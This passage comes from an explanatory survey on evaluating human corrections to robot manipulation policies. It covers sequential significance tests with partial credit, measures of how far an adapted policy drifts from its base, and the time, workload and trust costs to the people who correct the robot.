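where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much one pair counts. With ξ = 0.5, each rescue multiplies X by 1.5, each harm halves it, and other pairs leave it unchanged. If the adapted policy is no better than the base, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Researchers can therefore stop and report an improvement as soon as it does. Eight rescues without a harm are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. With one harm, it takes ten. The full method adjusts ξ before each new pair, based on the earlier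 ones.

The test also accepts partial credit, so a robot that completes 90% of a task scores more than one that never moves. Snyder and colleagues applied it to earlier recordings of two policies on five real tasks, with a planned total of 500 trials. STEP, the most efficient sequential test for plain success or failure, would have used 376 trials, while their test with partial credit would have used 286. In simulation, partial credit cut the total by about 70%. Neither test reached a conclusion on every task within the planned number of trials, which is the appropriate result when two policies perform too similarly to tell apart.

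*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the exact test conditions, several measures besides success, a statistical analysis and a description of how the robot failed. For language corrections, the conditions should include who wrote each sentence, what they had seen beforehand and how many versions they tried.

### How far has the behaviour moved?

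Two policies can have the same success rate but move very differently. Someone who asks for a lower grasp presumably wants the rest of the movement to stay the same, so it is worth measuring how much the adapted policy differs from the original.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one such measure for a policy that gives explicit probabilities. For a policy that outputs movements, the average squared difference between the two policies' actions is a simpler one. The comparison has to use the same observations for both policies, because once one arm has gone lower, they receive different observations, and even identical policies would then act differently.

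Large departures from the original policy are a rough warning sign of harm. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a randomly chosen harmed episode had a larger peak correction to the arm than a randomly chosen kept episode about 82% of the time for the two editors trained with a penalty, but only 62% of the time for the editor with the fixed limit. If there were no connection, the figure would be 50%. Attempts to shrink only the suspicious corrections worked no better than shrinking all of them equally.

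An average can also make a decisive change look negligible. The push that lowered the hand by 1.2 centimetres in the earlier example peaked at 0.4 and lasted 0.3 seconds. The squared difference is only about 0.0002 when averaged over all seven numbers in each of the 266 actions of a 13.3-second episode, but a centimetre at the moment of grasping can decide whether the robot picks up the bowl. Reporting the size and timing of the largest departure along with the average would help reveal such changes.

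How far an adapted policy departs from the base policy is also different from how far it takes the robot from familiar situations. In Cui and colleagues' drawer task, people who could correct the robot kept its hand closer to the positions in the training data than people who could not. Their corrections changed the robot's actions to bring it back toward those positions. When the base policy is heading somewhere unfamiliar, the person may be right to ask for a large departure from it.

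### What does it cost the person?

The simplest measures of effort are the number of corrections and the time each one takes. In Kwon and colleagues' study, each corrective sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write, and the robot reused it for ten trials. With an unfamiliar object, corrections raised success from 2 to 24 trials out of 30, or about 7.3 extra successes per ten trials. At 60 seconds per sentence, each extra success took about eight seconds of writing, plus a share of the time spent watching the original failure. If the robot could use the sentence only once, 60 seconds of writing would produce at most one success, and the person might as well move the object by hand.

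A robot can need less human correction over time if it remembers what people tell it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* tested a robot with and without human corrections and a library of stored skills. When the library already contained skills, the robot needed fewer corrections, and its success rate did not fall. People could also correct errors that the robot's sensors missed. For example, when a faulty depth estimate made the gripper release an object too high above a surface, a person could see the gap at once.

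The result of a comparison can depend on the time limit. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of attempts that succeeded within a given time, including the time for calls to the reasoning model. Within one minute, their system succeeded in 53% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra controlling the robot alone succeeded in 1%. Within five minutes, the figures were 86% and 81%. Plotting success against the person's time would similarly suit a comparison between speaking, pressing keys and demonstrating.

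Time doesn't measure how tiring a method is, so many studies use the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) uses a version of it to compare guiding a robot arm by hand, using a joystick and gesturing. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, effort, frustration and their satisfaction with the result from 1 to 7. They also say how much they trust what the robot has learned and which method they would use again. Trust is worth comparing with the robot's reliability, since people who trust a badly corrected robot may stop watching it.

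A correction is useful only if someone notices the problem and chooses to intervene. *BlenDAgger* (2026) measures both in a study of physical corrections, in which fourteen people with little robot experience compared two ways of intervening. They rated how well they knew when the robot needed correcting and how willing they were to step in. Questionnaires need checking as much as success rates do. In this study, answers to another group of questions about whether the robot helped people give corrections agreed so poorly with one another that their average means little.

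The results of user studies also depend on what participants have to do. Cui and colleagues had each person try all three control methods in a shuffled order, so that practice with one would not consistently favour another. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, each correction changed the behaviour the participant saw next, so five corrections from one person are not five independent tests. People at home may also change their minds when they see what the robot does with their first sentence, and a study that assigns preferences to participants cannot measure this.
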